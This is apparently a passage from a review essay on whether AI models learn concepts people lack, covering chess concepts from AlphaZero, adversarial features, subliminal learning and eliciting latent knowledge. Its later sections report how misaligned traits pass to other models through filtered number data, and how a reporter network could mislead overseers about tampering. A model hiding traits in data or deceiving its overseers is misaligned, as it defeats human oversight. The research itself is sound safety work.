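Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, not only close ones. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour measures stayed near 0.85. Models agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. The researchers therefore propose a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

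The weaker hypothesis may be weaker than the evidence requires. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that calibrating the best match over layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, using Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems fair.

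Even agreement about neighbours depends on how fine the comparison is. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Koepke and colleagues in which the overlap between models' neighbours fell sharply when the researchers added many more pictures but kept the number of neighbours fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a terrier might be any other dogs, but in a huge one they would be other terriers in similar poses. Models can agree on which pictures show dogs but disagree on which terriers are most alike. This would be consistent with sharing the coarse concept *dog* and differing in the finer distinctions where unfamiliar concepts might be.

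Philosophers have objected more to the interpretation of the measurements than to the measurements themselves. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but points out that the "reality" in Huh and colleagues' mathematics is a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation and so isn't something representations could converge to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), measures based on correlation cannot settle what a representation is about. Even a perfect match between two models would not show whether an internal state stands for dogs or for dogs and some wolves.

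### Direct comparisons with people

Some human concepts also appear in models. Huh and colleagues reproduce a finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) report that high-level visual representations in the human brain align with the representations of large language models. Comparisons of how people and models group things have more mixed results.

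In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, for example, language models matched human categories better than they matched human judgments of how typical each item is of its category. The researchers sorted each model's activations for words like "robin" and "chair" into groups and compared these with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best layers averaged about 0.55. Correlations with the typicality judgments were below 0.2 for most models. Size didn't help much. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 on categories and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. This doesn't look like the rise towards human concepts that Olah's conjecture predicts, though the researchers couldn't examine closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, and the models they tested differed in training as well as size.

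The researchers also argue that models compress more efficiently than people. They score a grouping $C$ of items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X; C) + \beta \cdot \text{spread}$$

where $I(X;C)$ is how many bits the group reveals about which item is meant, the spread is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two (they used 1). Eight items in two groups of four have $I = 1$ bit, because naming the group halves the possibilities. Lower scores are better, and the models' groupings always beat the human categories. But the procedure that formed the models' groups works by minimizing spread, which is one of the two things the score penalizes, so the models had a built-in advantage. People also didn't design *furniture* to be compact in anyone's activations. The safer conclusion is that the two sets of categories answer to different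 demands.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision models and people agree about abstract categories. Models and people picked the odd one out of three pictures, and the researchers compared the models' choices with the majority human choice. Guessing would match the majority a third of the time.

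| What the three pictures tested | Models as first trained | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% |
| Differences within one category | 46–63% | 66% |
| The boundary of a category | 70–94% | 89% |

The models did well at category boundaries, which many of them had learned from labelled pictures. They did worst on broad categories, where one model was barely above chance and placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Two much newer systems, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better.

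Muttenthaler and colleagues then tuned the models on simulated human judgments. Accuracy on broad categories rose to between 66% and 69%, higher than the agreement among individual people. The tuned models also learned new categories better from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons. This is decent evidence that human concepts are useful summaries of the world. But the models had not found these concepts before tuning, even though the concepts would have improved their performance, which is evidence against the claim that capable learners find them without help.

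Another study shows that a concept can seem human until someone makes this kind of comparison. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects with 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier. The study extracted the dimensions that best predicted each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network.

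Many of the network's dimensions appeared to have clear meanings. Participants gave them labels, heat maps highlighted the relevant parts of pictures, and images generated to maximize a dimension matched its label. By the usual standards of interpretability, these were human concepts. But the overall pattern of similarities correlated only moderately with the human one ($r = 0.55$), and even closely matched dimensions differed in what they covered. A dimension that seemed to mean "animal" was low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and mesh. It could be a poor detector of animals or a good detector of something else. Davidson saw the same ambiguity in the friend who calls a ketch a yawl. People recognized the dimensions but missed these differences because they looked at the strongest examples and saw what they expected.

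### Two models can share a concept that people lack

Suppose two models trained on hospital records both group patients by a pattern in their blood tests that no doctor has noticed. For every patient, the models pick the same ten others as most similar, so the overlap between their lists is 1. Doctors, who group patients by diagnosis, would pick only one of those ten, so their overlap with either model is 0.1. A study that compared only the models would find perfect convergence, but this would not show that the models had converged on human concepts.

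Models can therefore agree for several reasons. They may have found the same structure in the world, whether or not people have found it too. They may also have learned from the same human photographs and writing, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about a system trained on something else. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

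There is some evidence that models differ from people in similar ways. Mahner and colleagues tested four networks besides VGG-16, and all four relied more on visual properties, such as roundness or colour, than people did. People relied mostly on what things are or what they are for. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found that their models organized pictures quite differently from one another at first and became more alike after learning from human judgments. At least some of the differences from human concepts were therefore specific to each model.

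None of these comparisons identified a concept that several models share and people lack, but the researchers weren't looking for one. Mahner and colleagues' method could be adapted to find one, and they suggest using it to compare networks with one another. Researchers could extract dimensions from two independently trained models and from people, then examine any that the models share but people don't. Such a dimension might be a quirk of the training data, especially if the models had learned from the same pictures. If it also appeared in models trained on different data and helped them predict something people can't, it would be a much better candidate for an unfamiliar concept.

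## Unfamiliar concepts found in trained models

Some researchers have tried to find particular concepts that a model uses and people lack, rather than only measuring how far models differ from people. Each candidate might simply lack a name, be easy or hard for people to learn, or be impossible to translate into human terms and therefore alien.

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts. Players have written about the game for centuries, so there is a decent record of what people know, and programs have long played better than any person.

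### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't already have.

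The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. Such positions probably involve ideas that the program learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, so for each position the researchers could compare the line it chose with worse lines it had explored.

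Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ the activations at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move $j$. The researchers look for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \;\text{ for all } t \text{ and } j$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero. If the chosen line gave activations of $(3, 1)$ and the worse line $(1, 1)$, only the first number would tell them apart, so $v$ should point along it. The idea is that AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of something, and $v$ is the direction of that something. When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. (As printed, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so the actual calculation must also demand some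 gap between the two sides.)

Many vectors found this way stand for familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected more positions, called prototypes, that satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher less than 20% of the time. They trained it to imitate the teacher on some prototypes and tested it on others. Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

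The next test was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. Call these $u_i^h$ for the human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's. The novelty score of $v$ is

$$N_k(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\|^2$$

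Each term is the error left after approximating $v$ as closely as possible with $k$ directions. If the error is 0.5 with the human directions and 0.4 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.1. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first test. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

The novelty test compares AlphaZero with human games rather than human knowledge, so a plan that grandmasters understand but rarely choose could pass as new. Schut and colleagues also report that AlphaZero's games span more dimensions than human games at the layers they studied (8,269 against 7,857 at one layer), although the positions themselves span slightly fewer. This is some evidence that AlphaZero's play contains something extra, but the extra dimensions don't necessarily correspond to extra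 concepts.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

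| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts by the usual formula. The gain is probably still real, but less certain than the published figure suggests.

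It is also unclear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. The student networks had a comparison condition with random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters didn't. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, but they think this is less likely for top players, who already look for such moves routinely.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put White's bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first sends the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle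 solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. The researchers think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines such ideas and where it applies them. They also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They describe it roughly as the player exploiting weaknesses for long-term goals and improving the placement of the pieces, which would also describe a great deal of good chess.

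If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, the concepts are of the hard-to-learn kind, since even world champions initially missed most of the moves. The study could not have identified an alien concept. It excluded candidates that another network couldn't quickly learn from examples, and these probably included the most difficult concepts. A concept that a network can learn might still be beyond people, but the five concepts on which no grandmaster improved don't show this, because the grandmasters had seen only four examples of each.

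### How far ordinary chess ideas go

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations, but the figures don't establish that. A layer close to the output may have discarded information no longer needed to choose a move, and a human concept can become harder to detect without a less familiar one replacing it.

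Another approach is to ask how much of a strong program's play people could explain with ideas that fit in a sentence. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models explain why Stockfish rates one move above another. Each explanation had to name a property of the position and express it as a short program that returns true or false.

The property should be true of positions that follow from the better move and false of those that follow from the worse one. It should also be false in a third group, where the player makes the better move but later loses the advantage. The score is the lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true in the third, so it described an incidental feature of the position.

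The models did badly when asked directly, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1%. Press and Golubev then had each model build a library of properties by testing them on 200,000 positions, and chose from the library for each move. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the best among eight models. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations about 60% of the time, but the margin of error includes 50%.

Concepts that people lack can explain only part of the remaining 70%. When the researchers used hindsight to pick the best property for each position, from those that all eight models had selected, the score was 66%, so much of the failure came from choosing the wrong idea when a good one was available.

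A few of the properties are odd. One counts only the pieces on the 16 central squares and requires a lead of two points there. This may be unfamiliar, but a chess player could learn it in a moment. The method also doesn't examine Stockfish's internal workings, so a property can predict the program's preferences even if the program doesn't use it.

### Machine-only synonyms

In neologism learning, researchers add a new word to a language model and train only that word's embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. To teach it a word for one-sentence answers, they added "Give me a ___ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in the gap, and paired each question with a one-sentence reply. They trained the embedding until such replies became more likely than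 Gemma's usual long ones.

They did the same for six other kinds of answer, including flattering and incorrect ones. They measured success as the share of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples that a word closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{train}} - x_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $x$ is a measurement such as the average number of sentences. The new words closed 92% of the gap on average, but the word for long answers closed only 36%.

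Since nothing else in Gemma had changed, the researchers could ask it in English what a new word meant. When they asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, one reply was "lack", which seemed wrong, so they tested it. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. The same test cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been exposed to the new word.

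Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to another but that has a similar effect on a model. They found others. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering (25% of the gap), and asking for a "tiny" one made it wrong more often (24%). But "record", another synonym Gemma gave for the one-sentence word, had no effect.

Some of these synonyms may reflect how the training began more than what the new words mean. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding. The words for flattering answers, for wrong answers and for answers that often use "like" all started as "single". Gemma's synonyms for the last of these were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and these synonyms had almost no effect. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".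 "Precise" closed 48% of the gap, but a person could guess that a precise answer tends to be short.

"Lack" is better evidence of a difference between people and models, but not of a new concept. Everyone has the concept of a short answer, and anyone can learn in a few seconds that "lack" produces one, so it belongs with the easy cases. Gemma could also often describe its new words in plain English. When the researchers replaced a new word with a description compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, the description closed 83% of the gap on average.

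A later experiment in the same paper comes closer to an unfamiliar concept. The researchers trained a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, against 28% with five examples in the prompt. It had partly learned to be brief, since 63% of these answers were also short. But when the researchers asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, and Gemma still met the probability criterion more often with the new words than with examples (24% against 11%).

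This concept can be defined in one line, but nobody could use the definition to sort answers without running Gemini. Someone who knows the definition is like someone who knows only that gloobish things make the red light flash. With practice, people might learn to recognize such answers, or at least some of what makes them probable. The concept looks hard to learn, but nobody has tried to teach it yet.

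### Image features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is a picture with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the invisible changes often alter real evidence that people don't see. Many researchers had for years treated the errors as flaws in the classifier.

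They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

for some $\rho > 0$, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

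For example, suppose $f$ is always 1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of pictures. Its usefulness is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If an invisible change can always flip it, its worst-case score is −1 for every picture, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness. The researchers write that, to a classifier, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature.

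The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a network on pictures that look mislabelled to people. Each picture was altered slightly so that a trained classifier would put it in a chosen class, and was then labelled with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, was altered until the classifier identified it as a cat, and was then labelled "cat". The new network still did well on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It must have learned from the invisible changes, so the patterns that make a classifier identify an image as a cat also occur in photographs of real cats.

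In another version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. From what was visible in the pictures, the network would therefore learn a consistent mistake. Networks trained this way still learned something that carried over to normal pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

Crawford and colleagues also found that the explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Some exploit blind spots in a single network, which the researchers call adversarial bugs. To identify these, they check whether an altered picture also changes the answers of similar networks trained from different random starts. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time after random flips, crops and changes of colour. Examples built to fool only one network went back to the correct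 label 86% of the time. Very weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features shared by several networks.

Robust and non-robust features are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain mainly robust features, but Crawford and colleagues report that it still contains non-robust ones. A network trained normally on their version of the set got only 2.0% of pictures right under attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained specifically to resist attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the invisible features are in general, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose representations from them alone.

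The work of Ilyas and colleagues is still the best evidence here that models use distinctions people lack, and it concerns cats and dogs, which people know well. They also warn that methods that make explanations look more sensible to people may hide features the model relies on.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* calls the features behind adversarial examples incomprehensible to humans, and *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* uses such examples to argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will never close. The experiments don't establish either claim. People may learn to measure and reason about features they can't see, as they did with infrared. The experiments also didn't isolate a single pattern that someone could try to learn, so the invisible evidence for "cat" could be one coherent property or thousands of weak correlations. The features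 are unfamiliar, but nobody knows whether people could learn to understand them.

### Owls in number sequences

Text that looks meaningless can also carry information between models. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that were purely lists of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

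Harmful traits pass on too. When the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, some calling for violence, even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. In another experiment, the student trained on the teacher's written solutions to school maths problems. Even after strict filtering of these solutions, about 8% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for controls.

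The student has to be trained on the numbers. When the researchers put them in the prompt instead, nothing happened. In these experiments, teacher and student also had to start from the same model or a closely matched one, and Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. Its simplest case takes only a few lines. Let both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training change them by $\Delta_T$. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each parameter. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

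$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Therefore

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \|J \Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never goes against the teacher's, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs also differ for other reasons, and the argument no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step, so it helps explain the effect but doesn't predict how strong it will be.

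Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling the teacher to love an animal works roughly like adding one fixed vector to its activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. They also steered teachers with random vectors, and students learned those too, although the vectors corresponded to no recognizable trait.

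A random vector that passes from one model to another probably isn't an alien concept, or a concept at all, because a vector added equally in every case doesn't group cases or distinguish between them. If there is an unfamiliar distinction here, it is between numbers generated by a model with a bias toward owls and numbers generated by a model without one.

Some of that distinction is quite simple. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, made new lists of independently chosen numbers that preserved only how often a teacher used each number at the start of its replies. These lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in small models called Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in another family, OLMo. A person could see the differences in frequency on a bar chart, but could not tell from the chart that they had anything to do with owls.

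Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of training that learns a small correction to a model's weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

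Tang and colleagues later found the effect after training all of a small model's weights. They also found a far weaker effect between models with different starting parameters and architectures. Among Pythia students that beat every control, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting parameters and were trained on data in a different order. So the effect doesn't require shared starting parameters, but most of the signal seems specific to one model.

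The trait a student model picks up from its teacher is often easy to name, and sometimes cruder than the teacher's own. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a model that hated cats. These students named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of a cat-loving model (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had mainly picked up the topic of cats rather than the hatred. Although the training included no images, representations of unrelated images moved towards the teacher's topic in 53 of 56 students.

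Amjith and colleagues also recovered the topic from the student itself, using their "weight lens", which translates the changes in a student's weights into words from the model's vocabulary. The lens identified the trait of nearly every student. The numbers carried an ordinary concept, even though a reader could not see it in them.

The method compares weight changes with directions for known words, so it is less suited to a trait that has no word. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a similar limitation in earlier defences, which require someone to know which trait is being passed on. Traits can also change as they pass from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour could raise a student's preference for related colours, sometimes by more than its preference for the favourite itself.

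Models can pass on more complicated things in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers used 50,000 examples to train a teacher model on an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs. The student model learned the mapping from text that had nothing to do with it. The researchers knew the mapping because they had made it up, but the process doesn't seem to require anyone to have a name for what the student learns.

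Subliminal learning is weak evidence for unfamiliar concepts, since the traits in most of the experiments were already familiar. The category of numbers generated by the owl-loving model might be a hard concept to learn, though someone with enough examples and some statistics could perhaps tell them from other numbers, at least for one model.

### Proteins and proofs

In biology, unlike in chess, researchers can compare the features of a protein or genome model with databases of known structures and functions, then test a promising mismatch in the laboratory. But a feature that matches no entry may still represent a familiar concept. It may detect a known structure in a protein that nobody has annotated yet, which would be a useful discovery but not a new concept. A stronger candidate for an unfamiliar concept would be a feature that groups proteins biologists had no reason to group, and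 predicts something about them that an experiment then confirms. Biologists could probably learn such a concept from the experiment, even if they didn't understand how the model detects it.

In mathematics, a model may have to invent a concept while working on a problem. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) argues that a chess player can handle any single position with ideas learned beforehand, whereas a single mathematical problem can require a concept that doesn't exist yet. Its example is colouring, which isn't available to someone who thinks only about where to place pieces. In a classic puzzle, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Trying out placements could take a very long time. Colouring shows that the task is impossible, because each domino covers one black square and one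 white, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

Colouring may have been hard to find, but it is easy to learn once somebody points it out. A proof found by an AI system could contain an idea of this kind, and a written proof has the advantage that people can read its definitions. The proof could also consist of thousands of correct steps with no reusable idea. If mathematicians used a concept from an AI system's proof to solve other problems, that would show that the concept was useful and that people could learn it.

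## Ontology identification, or finding our concepts in a machine's world model

Researchers also need to work in the other direction, starting with a familiar concept such as *diamond* or *human being* and looking for it in a system that may not represent it in any obvious way. A system's ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations it uses to model the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in that ontology corresponds to the things people name and care about.

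### Diamonds without atoms

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the standard example in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. A programmer wants an AI system to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, a goal that seems much easier to define than happiness or fairness. A carbon atom is part of a diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The programmer therefore gives the system a model that represents the world as atoms, in which carbon is type 6, and a goal that counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others.

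Then the system gets evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic objects. A sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, and would carry on making diamonds. The program contains no instruction to do this. Suppose the system can consider only universes made of classical atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the evidence contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the system's camera. The system would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do in ours.

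People might not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since physicists could still discover something beneath quarks. Or they might know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find one in the system's model. Arbital expects the second problem to arise first, because a system is likely to discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. Interpretability researchers also face this second problem.

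Part of the translation requires deciding what a concept should cover. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and the original definition doesn't settle whether it counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who knew everything about chimpanzees' brains would still have to decide how far to extend a concept that people had formed with other cases in mind.

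### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had earlier used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its old goal no longer has a clear meaning. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings avoids such a crisis, because the readings keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders want the agent to change the world, and it might manipulate its sensors instead.

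De Blanc's proposal is to translate the goal. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $O_1$ the new one, and $U$ a function that scores the states of $O_0$. If $\phi$ translates each new state into old ones, then $U \circ \phi$ scores the new states. To find $\phi$, and a second map $\psi$ in the opposite direction, de Blanc requires that each model be able to stand in for the other. Let the matrix $T^x$ give the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and let $A$ give the probability of each observation in each state. The two maps should then minimize

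$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

where $D$ measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. The first term, for example, is small if translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back gives about the same answer as the new model. (The printed formula has an extra factor in both observation terms that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows the paper's verbal description.)

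De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. The best map from ten attempts matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle ones, so the goal carried over perfectly. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the formula would have given the new second cell a score of 1 and the middle cell 0.503, without using any information about whether anyone wanted the middle cell to count.

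De Blanc acknowledges that the method is impractical for large models. An unsigned comment on Arbital's page objects more broadly that the whole problem comes from writing the goal by hand in the terms of one ontology. The commenter argues that whatever process first taught a system what a programmer is could also find programmers again under new physics. This seems right about modern models, since nobody writes "type 6" into them, but it leaves open whether training teaches the intended concept.

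### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, address that question for trained networks. The organization they worked with, the Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Their example is a vault that contains a diamond:

1. A network called the predictor receives the camera's view so far and a planned series of actions by the vault's machinery. It predicts what the camera will show next.
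2. The system searches for a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. Some plans lead to a good video and a bad result. For example, a thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.
4. Researchers add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"
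5. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues then imagine that the predictor and the person each use a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space. The *direct translator* is a reporter that finds the points where the diamond is and converts them into an answer such as "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag". The *human simulator* is a reporter that uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

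| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | no | yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, because people would label the third one wrongly. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the data don't favor either one. If people do mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes. With 100 wrong labels in a million, a perfect translator would disagree with 100 labels and a perfect simulator with none.

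Christiano and colleagues point out that De Blanc's map has a similar weakness. If the diamond is stolen but the sensors behave exactly as they would with it in place, the old state that best predicts their behavior is "the diamond is in place", so the map translates the theft into that state.

Better-informed labellers help only up to a point. The person who planned a theft can label it correctly even if an observer would miss it, which rules out a reporter that simulates the observer. But training could still produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed person. Suppose the predictor has learned something about transistors that nobody knows, and a plan uses it to corrupt the camera's memory. The best-informed person would miss this, and so would that reporter. The direct translator would still answer that the diamond was gone. Unfamiliar concepts therefore matter even when the question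 is about a familiar object like a diamond.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proal that uses pairs of worlds with identical predicted videos, one with the diamond and one without. It rewards reporters whose answers differ between the two worlds, which seems to penalize the pure human simulator because it has to give the same answer in both. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by letting its answers depend on an irrelevant hidden detail, such as the temperature of the pedestal.

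### When translation takes longer than simulation

A more obvious remedy is to favor simpler reporters by penalizing length. This might select the translator, which needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator has to model how people reason about everything in view.

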